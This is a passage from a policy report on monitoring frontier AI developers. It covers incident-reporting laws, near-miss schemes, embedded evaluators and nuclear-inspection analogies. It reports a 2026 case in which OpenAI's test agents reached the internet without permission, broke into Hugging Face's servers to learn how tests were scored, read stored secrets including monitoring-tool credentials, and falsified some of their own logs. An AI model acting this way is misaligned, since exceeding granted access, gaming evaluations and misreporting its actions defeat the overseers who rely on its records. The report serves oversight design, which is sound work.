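| Reported incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 1.5 |
| Share of all incidents that companies reported | 25% | 50% |
| Estimated incidents | 80 | 120 |
| Estimated incidents per million agent-hours | 8 | 3 |

The number of reports tripled and the number of incidents rose by 50%, but incidents per hour of agent use fell by more than half. A regulator should use the rate to judge whether agents are getting safer, and the total number of incidents to decide how many investigators to hire.

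The share of incidents reported is the hardest number to get. One way to estimate it, which biologists use to count animals, is to compare two lists that different people compiled independently:

estimated total = company reports × outsiders' findings ÷ incidents on both lists

If companies reported 60 incidents in the second year, outside researchers found 40, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 20, or 120. This is probably too low, because conspicuous incidents are likely to be on both lists and well-hidden ones on neither.

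The method also depends on outsiders looking for incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A chart of public disclosures would show a sudden rise in break-ins in the summer of 2026, but some of that rise must reflect companies searching their records and deciding to disclose what they found.

### Who must report, and how fast

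By July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 followed, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline |
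|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
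| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same definition as California's | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, as the governor announced at signing |

Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, have a separate duty to report incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty's first aim as an early warning system. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but that summer the first major amendment to the Act came into force, which the Commission had proposed partly to give companies more time with high-risk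 systems.

Most of these triggers require harm to have happened, which limits their value as a warning. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the American definition, in which three of the four categories require actual injury, death or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

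Arnold and Llerena argue that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, until somebody has investigated. A rule that requires a report only once the company has those answers therefore defeats its own purpose. They would have companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security.

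The American reports also lack detail, since companies must provide little more than a date and a brief summary. However, the text of SB 53 that CounselStack reproduces does require a company to state whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. Without that information, a monitoring body couldn't compare the risks before and after release.

### The July break-in: who knew what, and when

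On 26 August, OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) uses that account to identify two warnings that came weeks before the attack. The dates of the later events come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

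| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | OpenAI staff |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the tests continue | OpenAI staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion and stops it | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they are |
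| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement | The public, but still not whose agents they are |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials and learns that it already has, because of the same attack | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the May and June warnings | The public |

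About eight weeks passed between the first warning and OpenAI's announcement, and another five before the public learned about the warning. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A company that relies on such a tool may miss the next incident if its agents can tamper with the tool.

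Wijk and colleagues found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the tests, because many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The researchers also found that agents had made small falsifications to the logs of their own actions in about 7% of the logs they evaluated, which is a problem for any investigator who relies on an agent's log.

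The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 logs, largely with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Nobody independent has therefore published an account of why staff let the tests continue after the June alert, which may be the most useful thing for other companies to learn.

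#### Which duties applied

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" under the state's law, SB 53, Mission Local reports. The legislator who chairs the committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

The state reached its view before some of the relevant facts were public. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the deception test was hard to apply because outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Evidence of falsified logs came out 16 days after the hearing. It strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, though a company could still argue that the break-in didn't materially increase the risk of catastrophe. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, which had opposed the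 law, has since asked the state to strengthen it.

Lawyers in Europe disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the July break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the duty to report applies only when a released model is involved, OpenAI could have had a much stronger argument for not reporting if it had been testing only its internal model.

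OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but its other cases are less clear. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed nothing about RubyGems or the German website. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this for RubyGems. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that the Commission had confirmed a filing about the website but would not say when it arrived. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right without a public register of filings. The register would need to list only the company, the date and the type of incident, which would reveal few trade secrets.

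#### What a monitoring body would have seen

A monitoring body that relied on the press would have learned on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked a company, and on 21 July that it belonged to OpenAI. Access to the EU filing might have added detail, but the filing could not have come before the attack, because OpenAI didn't know until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

A rule that covered near misses could have produced a warning. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. If companies had been required to report within 15 days whenever agents reached the internet without permission, a report on the May events would have arrived by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack. But a report on the June alert would not have been due until 12 July, when the attack was already under way. With a 72-hour deadline,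 it would have been due by 30 June.

An early report might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI's on-call staff knew more than any regulator would have and thought it safe to continue. But a monitoring body could have seen two warnings from one company in about a month and asked what had changed after the first. It could also have told other developers to check their own test environments, which some of them needed to do, judging by what Anthropic and Meta later disclosed.

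The trigger in such a rule would have to be a plain fact, such as an agent crossing a boundary its developer had set. If the trigger depended on whether staff thought the event was serious, the June alert would probably never have been reported externally.

### Near misses and the aviation precedent

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for more transparency about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that international action might be achievable on detecting and sharing incidents. Qiao and colleagues found that few countries have stable arrangements for doing this.

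Aviation has tracked incidents and near misses for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began receiving the reports instead. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings. Britain has had a similar confidential scheme, now run by an independent charity, since 1982.

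The FAA will also normally waive the penalty if a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years can't claim it.

The easiest part of the aviation model to copy would be its use of separate bodies to receive reports and enforce the rules. In the EU, the AI Office does both, on behalf of the Commission, which can fine the company that reported. California is closer to the aviation model, since its emergency office receives the reports and its attorney general brings the cases. An international body with no power to punish could receive reports as NASA does, provided its member states agreed not to demand them for use in court.

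Immunity would be harder. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, which whistleblower protection could partly address. Their employers fear lawsuits. After the July break-in, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, California's opened an investigation, and others asked the company to preserve documents. No international body could promise to stop any of that, because it would take a law passed by the host state. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has said filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that is much weaker than immunity.

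Anonymity also works less well in a small industry. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so rivals could often guess which one a warning described. A monitoring body could immediately send out only the technical advice that others need to protect themselves, and save the account of what happened for a quarterly summary covering several companies. Arnold and Llerena likewise suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and letting them submit a short notice first and the details later.

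Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, but an AI company may not notice what its agents have done. OpenAI's agents, for example, posted on a stranger's website for two months. A near-miss reporting scheme for AI would therefore have to require companies to keep logs and search them. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of cases across all the major developers.

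Even invited investigators feel the pressure that confidential schemes are meant to relieve. Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A body with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about this because it would not need an invitation.

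Immunity for companies that report incidents needs limits. Nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the company decided to let the tests continue after the June alert. A sensible rule would protect a company that reported the May events promptly, and withdraw the protection if it then ignored a second warning of the same kind. The rule would also need to stop companies from reporting a serious incident as a near miss to get gentler treatment. Aviation excludes accidents from its confidential reporting scheme and gives them to separate investigators. For AI, somebody other than the company would have to decide whether an event was a serious incident or a near miss.

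## Reporting duties and access to companies

Even under a strict near-miss reporting rule, OpenAI's own staff would have written the reports on the May and June warnings, and nobody outside the company could have checked what they left out. A monitoring body that relies on company figures needs some way to verify them. Most companies will publish a policy document but are much warier of letting outsiders read their training logs.

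| Access | What it reveals | Main cost to the company | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Policies, and the results the company chooses to publish | Staff time, some help to rivals | Everyone |
| Confidential reports to a government | Risk assessments, internal use, incidents | Possible leaks, and evidence for a case against it | The EU AI Office and some US states |
| Outside testing | What one model can do | Engineers' time, perhaps a delayed release | Government institutes, METR and other evaluators |
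| Evaluators inside the company | How the company trains, uses and checks its models | Trade secrets in the hands of people it doesn't employ | METR and a few others, at Anthropic |
| Inspection of sites and records | Whether the company left anything out | Disruption, and little control over what outsiders see | Courts and regulators in particular cases, but no standing inspectorate |

### What companies publish

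The OECD runs the broadest public scheme, which grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process that the G7 countries began in 2023. Organisations voluntarily answer 39 questions about how they manage the risks of AI, and the OECD publishes the answers online. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 reports submitted by November 2025. Nine were from Japan and seven from the United States, and three of the organisations had fewer than ten employees.

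The reports are hard to compare. They run from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen describe practices across a whole organisation, ten mix these with details of particular models, and one is mainly about a model. Most organisations didn't separate the measures they already used from those they were planning or piloting. Many described attempts to provoke their models into misbehaving, but few gave an error rate or any other figure showing how well the models resisted.

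Bogen and colleagues blame some of this on the questions, which often ask only whether an organisation does something. They also suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they have the staff to give more. Some of these companies answered with links to their own documents. A company can edit a linked page, so a reader comparing two years of reports can't be sure what the earlier one originally contained.

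Bogen and colleagues propose remedies such as some quantitative measures, a set of minimum expectations and a note of which parts an outsider has audited. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is now in version 2.0, which is meant to attract a wider range of organisations. That could make comparison even harder. Eligibility depends on where an organisation is based, and the rules appear to exclude Chinese developers. A monitoring body could use the reports to learn how companies organise their safety work, but not to identify trends.

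### What governments receive in confidence

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice give the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, around the time it goes on sale. In it, they describe their tests and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months. The public gets a summary at most. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

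California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. This is the closest existing duty to a quarterly report on unreleased models, but the company writes the summary itself. Companies may remove trade secrets from their public documents if they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

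Three US states have laws that require safety frameworks, according to ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also require at least one independent evaluator and regular reports on a developer's overall risk.

Few outsiders have been able to compare a company's risk report with the evidence behind it. METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. In August, Anthropic stated more firmly in its public report than in the private version how much AI had sped up its research. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the speedup as "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

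Confidential reports can therefore contain important information that public ones lack, but they can still be inadequate. In October, the AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were inadequate.

### The Paris Declaration

Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. The leaders were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Their promises, published on Government.nl, vary widely in strength.

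| Subject | What the signatories wrote | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Agreed |
| Known risks | Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Committed |
| Shutdown | Developers will be able to stop models under their control, including during training and internal use | Committed |
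| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Committed |
| Independent evaluation | Developers will support it where appropriate, consistent with existing practice | Committed, with conditions |
| Rapid alert systems | Such systems are essential and should build on existing arrangements | Committed in principle, with nobody assigned to build them |
| Incidents | There is value in aligning classifications and sharing warning signs | Recognised |
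| A cooperation mechanism | There is value in exploring whether one would help | To be explored |

The promised repository would be the most useful commitment for a monitoring body, because analysts anywhere could compare results without negotiating access. But the signatories set no deadline and named no host, and each will presumably decide which of its findings are sensitive. The commitment on incidents has the weakest wording, even though a common classification matters most there. Without one, two companies could give the same kind of event different labels, just as OpenAI relabelled the July break-in.

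The condition on independent evaluation lets developers that already admit evaluators continue to do so, but a developer that admits none could argue that this is its existing practice.

### Employees who report concerns

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has left out of its reports, which no amount of checking the reports themselves will do. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden training run, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

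1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If only ten people know, it falls to 18%. As AI takes over more research, fewer employees will know about any one project, so this source of information is likely to weaken just when a monitoring body needs it more.

The EU AI Office has run a whistleblower channel since November 2025. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and it protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

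Since 2016, US federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law, but only if they tell a lawyer or a federal, state or local official. An engineer who took a document containing trade secrets to an international body would not clearly be protected. Much of what would interest the body, such as a decision to skip code reviews, may not be illegal, so reporting it might not be protected either. Until host states change their laws, it would be safer for whistleblowers to go to a national authority, which could pass on the substance without the documents if it were willing to share it.

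### Testing from outside

Evaluators can test a model through the same kind of connection that customers use, so this is the easiest access for a company to grant. But it reveals little about anything except that model.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. The framework relies on private assessors for another set of checks, but the institute notes that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

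American officials already have informal influence over model releases. According to ARI, the Trump administration has regularly prevented the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. A monitoring body could learn little from such a decision, because outsiders would not know which test the model had failed, or whether it had failed one.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outsiders continuing access, much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. In November, Amodei (2026) made this one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposal is modelled on bank supervision. In *AI*, Parekh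 (2026), who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, recognised the arrangement from the examiners whom the Federal Reserve and other supervisors place in banks.

Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access without waiting for a law, as the company announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received desks and company equipment and could use internal tools.

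The evaluators saw information that no outside test could have revealed. METR's account, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists compute figures for each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's performance. Such a forecast could give a monitoring body warning of a model before the company had finished training it.

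Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic had no veto over METR's conclusions, and EconoTimes reported that it could require redactions. Both are true, because METR can publish its conclusions but Anthropic can remove any non-public information that supports them. In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In November, its findings did depend on redacted material, and METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

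Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from a few cases marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. Two projects are limited evidence, but deeper access may well produce more findings that the public can't check.

Someone other than the public could check the redactions. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. An international body couldn't issue a subpoena, but an evaluator's contract could name the body as a recipient of the unredacted version.

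### Access that the company can withdraw

Banks admit examiners because the law requires it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without that legal force and the threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator doing similar work alongside the company's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before it collapsed in 2001.

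*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, and a team of six at each of five developers would take 30 of them.

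METR accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept extensive free use of the companies' models, which Gyges considers a payment in kind.

METR's published findings dispute parts of two of Anthropic's risk reports, so they don't suggest that Anthropic has captured METR. The objection that Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked is much harder to answer. A company's power to end access puts pressure on outside investigators, and those who investigated the July break-in felt it after only a short visit to OpenAI.

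A legal right of access would help, as Amodei's own proposal for legislation implies, but it wouldn't be enough. Examiners were already working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and didn't prevent it.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Together that is about $400 million a year, more than the regular budget for nuclear safeguards worldwide. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damaging finding could hurt its sales.

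In June Anthropic proposed a partial solution. Developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient one, The Decoder reports. A monitoring body could assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers. American national banks already fund their main federal supervisor through fees, but they can't choose or dismiss their examiners.

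### How nuclear inspectors check for omissions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more experience than any other international body of checking what states declare. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors then measure it, put seals on containers and install cameras. They also do some bookkeeping:

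unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 107 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement error could explain the difference, or somebody could have taken the plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so it would want to find the cause before the shortfall grew.

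Iraq passed checks of this kind. It had joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections didn't cover. Iraq had passed the earlier checks because its government left the secret programme out of the accounts it gave inspectors.

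The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also declare related activities, such as uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also take swabs, which may reveal traces of enrichment long after it has stopped. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have it in force, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers can choose whether to accept inspections at all.

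An AI equivalent of the protocol would require companies to declare the resources behind a model, such as chip purchases, electricity contracts and research staff, and would let inspectors visit places the companies hadn't listed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests starting with usage reports from the largest data centres, which inspectors would later check against what they found on site. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

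The bookkeeping used for nuclear material works quite well for chips. In a 90-day quarter, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If a company's logs, including idle time, account for 205 million, the missing 11 million equal about 5,100 chips running all quarter.

### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors can detect diverted plutonium by checking whether any is missing, but this doesn't work for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An inspector could confirm that the weights were still on a company's servers without learning whether a second copy existed. A copy would also be easy to carry, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If a company deleted a model, inspectors couldn't find traces of it by swabbing surfaces, as they can with nuclear material.

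The purpose of AI computing is also harder to establish than that of nuclear material. Uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, so its presence alone is a reason for concern, whereas a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and to train a model on hacking the next. A company can also change what a model can do, or connect it to new tools, in an afternoon. The IAEA, by comparison, aims to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one to three months, because turning the material into a weapon takes time.

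The comparison with nuclear monitoring works best for hardware, where AI may even be easier to monitor. Belfield points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of equipment on the main international control list for nuclear exports, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA could therefore monitor where large models are trained. It would need other kinds of access to find out what those models can do or who has copies of them.

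### Three kinds of secret

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping competitors. That reason was commercial, but it is also a safety reason if faster rivals speed up the whole field.

Governments worry that reporting and inspections could harm national security. A test report that explains how a model got into a power company's network would be useful to an attacker. Some host states will also suspect the inspectors of spying, with some justification. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

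The monitoring body would itself be a valuable target for theft, since it would hold information about several companies at once. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Security at the companies is not reassuring either. RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.

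Even a small organisation has to work hard to keep such secrets. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, which staff use even when both people in a conversation already know the company. Only the researchers testing a model can see its output. Staff also learn to avoid less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a room display, or telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model. A body with staff from dozens of countries would find this harder.

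The simplest way for the international body to guard against leaks and theft would be to hold less sensitive information. It has no need to keep model weights, source code or instructions for dangerous experiments.

### Four ways to protect data, and what they lose

Suppose that in one quarter, five companies each report two cases of an agent crossing a boundary its developer had set. In the next quarter, four report one case each and the fifth reports seven.

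If the monitoring body received only an industry total, it would see a rise from 10 to 11 and probably do nothing. If it also received the highest figure for any company, it would see that figure rise from two to seven, but it wouldn't know which company to ask. A total also can't keep a company's figure confidential in a country with only one frontier developer, because the two figures are the same.

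The host state could keep the detailed records and answer the body's questions, including which company was involved and what had happened, so little detail would be lost. But a government might protect a company it regards as a national asset. Nuclear safeguards offer a useful compromise. A state may keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, provided that inspectors can return to re-examine it. The state controls the documents but can't easily change them without the inspectors noticing.

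In a secure room, analysts could read all seven reports and see whether the incidents had a common cause, then leave with only their findings. This preserves the most detail about one company but is much less useful for comparing companies, because an analyst who saw the same fault in documents held in California and Beijing might not be allowed to say so. Common incident codes would help, since analysts could take the codes out of both rooms without the documents.

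The body could also give a few cleared analysts access to everything and send governments only the conclusions. But neither the United States nor China is likely to clear the other's citizens, so the body might end up with two teams that each saw only part of the information.

METR has considered a related system for company risk disclosures, in which the most sensitive details would go to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports METR's concern that a duty to disclose could encourage companies not to look for risks. Confidentiality rules would not fix that, so the body would have to require companies to look for risks as well as report what they find.

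The best compromise is probably to send the monitoring body a short list of figures for each named company, keep the supporting documents in the host state, where the body would have a right to return to them, and publish totals alongside the highest value. This would have revealed the jump from two to seven and shown which company to visit, without sending any logs abroad.

### A minimum quarterly report

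The draft below follows that approach. Most developers should already have figures on compute, use and testing, but they may have to start collecting figures on code review and research decisions.

| Item | Who holds it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute owned and rented, in H100 equivalents | Developer and its cloud providers, reporting separately | Monitoring body, with the industry total published |
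| Shares of compute for capabilities research, other research, customers and idle chips | Developer, checked by an auditor | Monitoring body |
| Every frontier model in training or internal use, with the date each began | Developer | Host state and monitoring body |
| Dangerous-capability results, with the test settings | Developer and any outside evaluators | Host state and monitoring body, with non-sensitive results published |
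| Agent-hours, split by whether agents could act without approval | Developer and its cloud providers | Monitoring body, with the industry total published |
| Share of AI-written code changes that people reviewed, and defect rates with and without review | Developer | Monitoring body |
| Number of major research decisions in which AI was crucial | Developer | Host state and monitoring body |
| Incidents and near misses, by common code | Developer | Host state and monitoring body, with the total and the highest figure published |
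| Access that the company refused, and redactions that affected a conclusion | Embedded evaluators | Monitoring body and the public |

Two of the items come from the developer and its cloud providers separately, so the body can compare their figures. The last comes from the evaluators because a company has little reason to disclose its own refusals. A company with no incidents should have to report zero, since a blank could also mean that nobody looked for any. A senior executive should sign the whole report, with penalties under the host state's law for false statements.

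Large developers already have a quarterly deadline in California, so the timetable should be manageable. How the information would reach an international body is less certain. SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention international bodies. At first, companies would probably have to send their figures directly, by agreement.

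Quarterly reports are frequent enough for compute and code review, but too slow for new models. If a company's staff began to use a model on 1 January and the report was due 30 days after the quarter ended, the monitoring body would hear about it at the end of April. At the rate METR measured in November, the longest time horizon could have doubled by then. The body would therefore need a separate notice within days of a company beginning to use a new frontier model internally.

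## Finding oversight gaps early

A monitoring body could learn from quarterly reports what each company is doing, but not whether the laws and regulators that govern it are keeping up. Someone inside a company can count code reviews and defects to judge whether checking has fallen behind the work, but nobody can do that for a whole country. The monitoring body could still look for places where part of the oversight is missing and work out which are getting worse fastest.

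### Four kinds of gap

Oversight needs a rule, an authority able to enforce it, information for that authority, and a control that people actually use. Any of these can be missing, and OpenAI's troubles in 2026 include examples of three of these gaps.

- No rule covers the activity. California's emergency office decided that even the July break-in fell below its reporting threshold, so the agents' unauthorised internet access in May almost certainly did too.
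- A rule exists, but nobody is able to enforce it. If CAISI had too few staff to meet the deadlines in the proposed American framework, developers could release their models without its evaluation.
- An authority has powers but no information. The EU AI Office has legal powers over OpenAI, but outside researchers were the ones who discovered its agents' posts on the German website.
- A control exists, but people don't use it. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the tests after the June security alert, but let them continue.

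National AI policy more broadly has similar weaknesses. Some countries have strong strategy documents but weak enforcement, while others have clear mandates but fragmented oversight, according to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025).

Knowing which part is missing helps because the remedies take very different amounts of time. Passing a law can take years, and recruiting people who can evaluate a frontier model may take many months. An authority that already has the power to ask for information might get it in weeks. A company that already has a control can start using it the same day.

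Closing one gap may also expose another. If California required companies to report unauthorised internet access, the companies would still have to notice it, and the state's emergency office would need people who could interpret the reports.

### Mapping activities to oversight

A monitoring body could search for these gaps with a large table.

1. List the activities that frontier companies and their customers carry out, with the main risks of each.
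2. For each activity, write down the rule that covers it, the authority that enforces the rule, the data that the authority receives, and a control that somebody has tested.
3. Mark every cell that is empty or only partly filled.
4. Rank the incomplete rows by how fast the demand for oversight is growing.

The table below shows the use of research agents inside a Californian company. For comparison, it also includes the release of a frontier model in Europe, which has much better oversight coverage.

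| | Research agents inside a Californian company | Release of a frontier model in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Agents introduce flaws or sabotage that carry over into the next model | Customers or attackers use the model to cause serious harm |
| Rule | Partial. SB 53 requires summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Filled. The AI Act imposes duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
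| Authority | Partial. The state's emergency office receives the summaries, but SB 53 gives it no right to inspect the company | Filled. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and impose fines |
| Data | Partial. The company writes the summaries and chooses what else to publish | Partial. The company reports on each model, and the AI Office can ask for more |
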